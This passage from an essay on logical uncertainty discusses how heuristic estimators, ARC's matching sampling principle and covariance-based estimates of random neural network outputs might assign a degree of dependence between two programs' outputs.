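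An estimator could also, in principle, give a degree of dependence for a pair of programs that resembles no earlier pair. Christiano and colleagues point out that methods like logical induction, by contrast, don't identify a good heuristic argument at first, and come to rely on such arguments only after they have predicted well.

But the degree would still be relative to a state of information, namely the set of arguments supplied. If that set included proofs of both outputs, the estimates would have to be 0 or 1, and the partial degree would disappear. An agent who knows both outputs could leave those proofs out, which is probably easier than forgetting what she knows. But she would then have to decide what else to leave out. For example, including a proof that the next digit is 7 would raise the degree between A and the original B from 0.8 to 1.

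The selection matters even more because a valid argument can make an estimate worse. Christiano and colleagues take three numbers, each either +1 or −1, and a default estimate of 0 for their sum. A proof that one of them is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof moves the estimate further from the truth. Christiano and colleagues expect that someone who looks for misleading arguments will usually find them.

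*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator not be able to predict its own errors. Logical inductors meet a similar condition, since their prices come to equal the prices they expect to have later. The requirement would rule out some systematic mistakes, but it wouldn't determine which arguments the agent should supply.

### Estimating without samples

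The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues wrote their paper, has since turned to a more concrete goal. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes a "matching sampling principle". Roughly, for any type of neural network, an estimator with a good enough explanation of the network's structure should estimate its average output as accurately as running random inputs through the network for the same amount of time.

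The estimator has to be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not formally defined. It must work from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose an initial argument puts a network's average output at 0, and the network then returns 1 on each of 100 tested inputs out of 2^n. Someone relying on the sample would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2^n until it had an explanation for the pattern. By the same standard, agreement between two programs on 100 inputs would be no reason to expect them to agree on another until someone explained why they agree. This standard comes close to distinguishing dependence from accidental agreement.

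In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) present an ARC method that beats sampling for one class of networks, simple layered networks with random weights. The method works through the layers, estimating how the units' activations vary together when the inputs are random. For networks of a fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, they prove that it can reach a given small error faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. In tests on networks 256 units wide, with a more common activation function, their best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. Handling trained networks remains an open problem.

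Wu and colleagues track covariances, among other quantities. These measure how strongly two units vary together and whether they vary in the same or opposite directions, so they provide a signed measure of dependence that comes from a network's structure and not from a record of its behaviour. But they describe variation across random inputs. Like the rate at which two known functions agree, they don't give a degree of dependence between two known programs on one known input. To get that, an estimator would have to treat some settled fact of logic as if it were random.

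In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC researcher Michael Winer writes that many of the group's methods break an estimate into parts that are "subjectively" uncorrelated. He explains subjective probability as the best guess of a smart gambler with limited computing power. Such a gambler might give a 50% chance that the trillionth digit of pi is even, and might see a positive correlation between two open conjectures in computer science, although reasonable people could disagree about its size. Winer adds that ARC has neither a complete account of what structure is nor a good way to encode it. ARC's best guess involves forms of compression that take running time into account.

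The steps that two programs share are the same for everyone, including someone who knows both results. They can explain why an agent who discovers them should stop treating the programs as independent. But to calculate a degree of dependence of 0.8 from the shared steps, the agent also needs a probability for whatever the programs don't share, such as whether the next digit of pi is 0. Someone who knows that digit can only assign a probability of 0 or 1 to its being 0.
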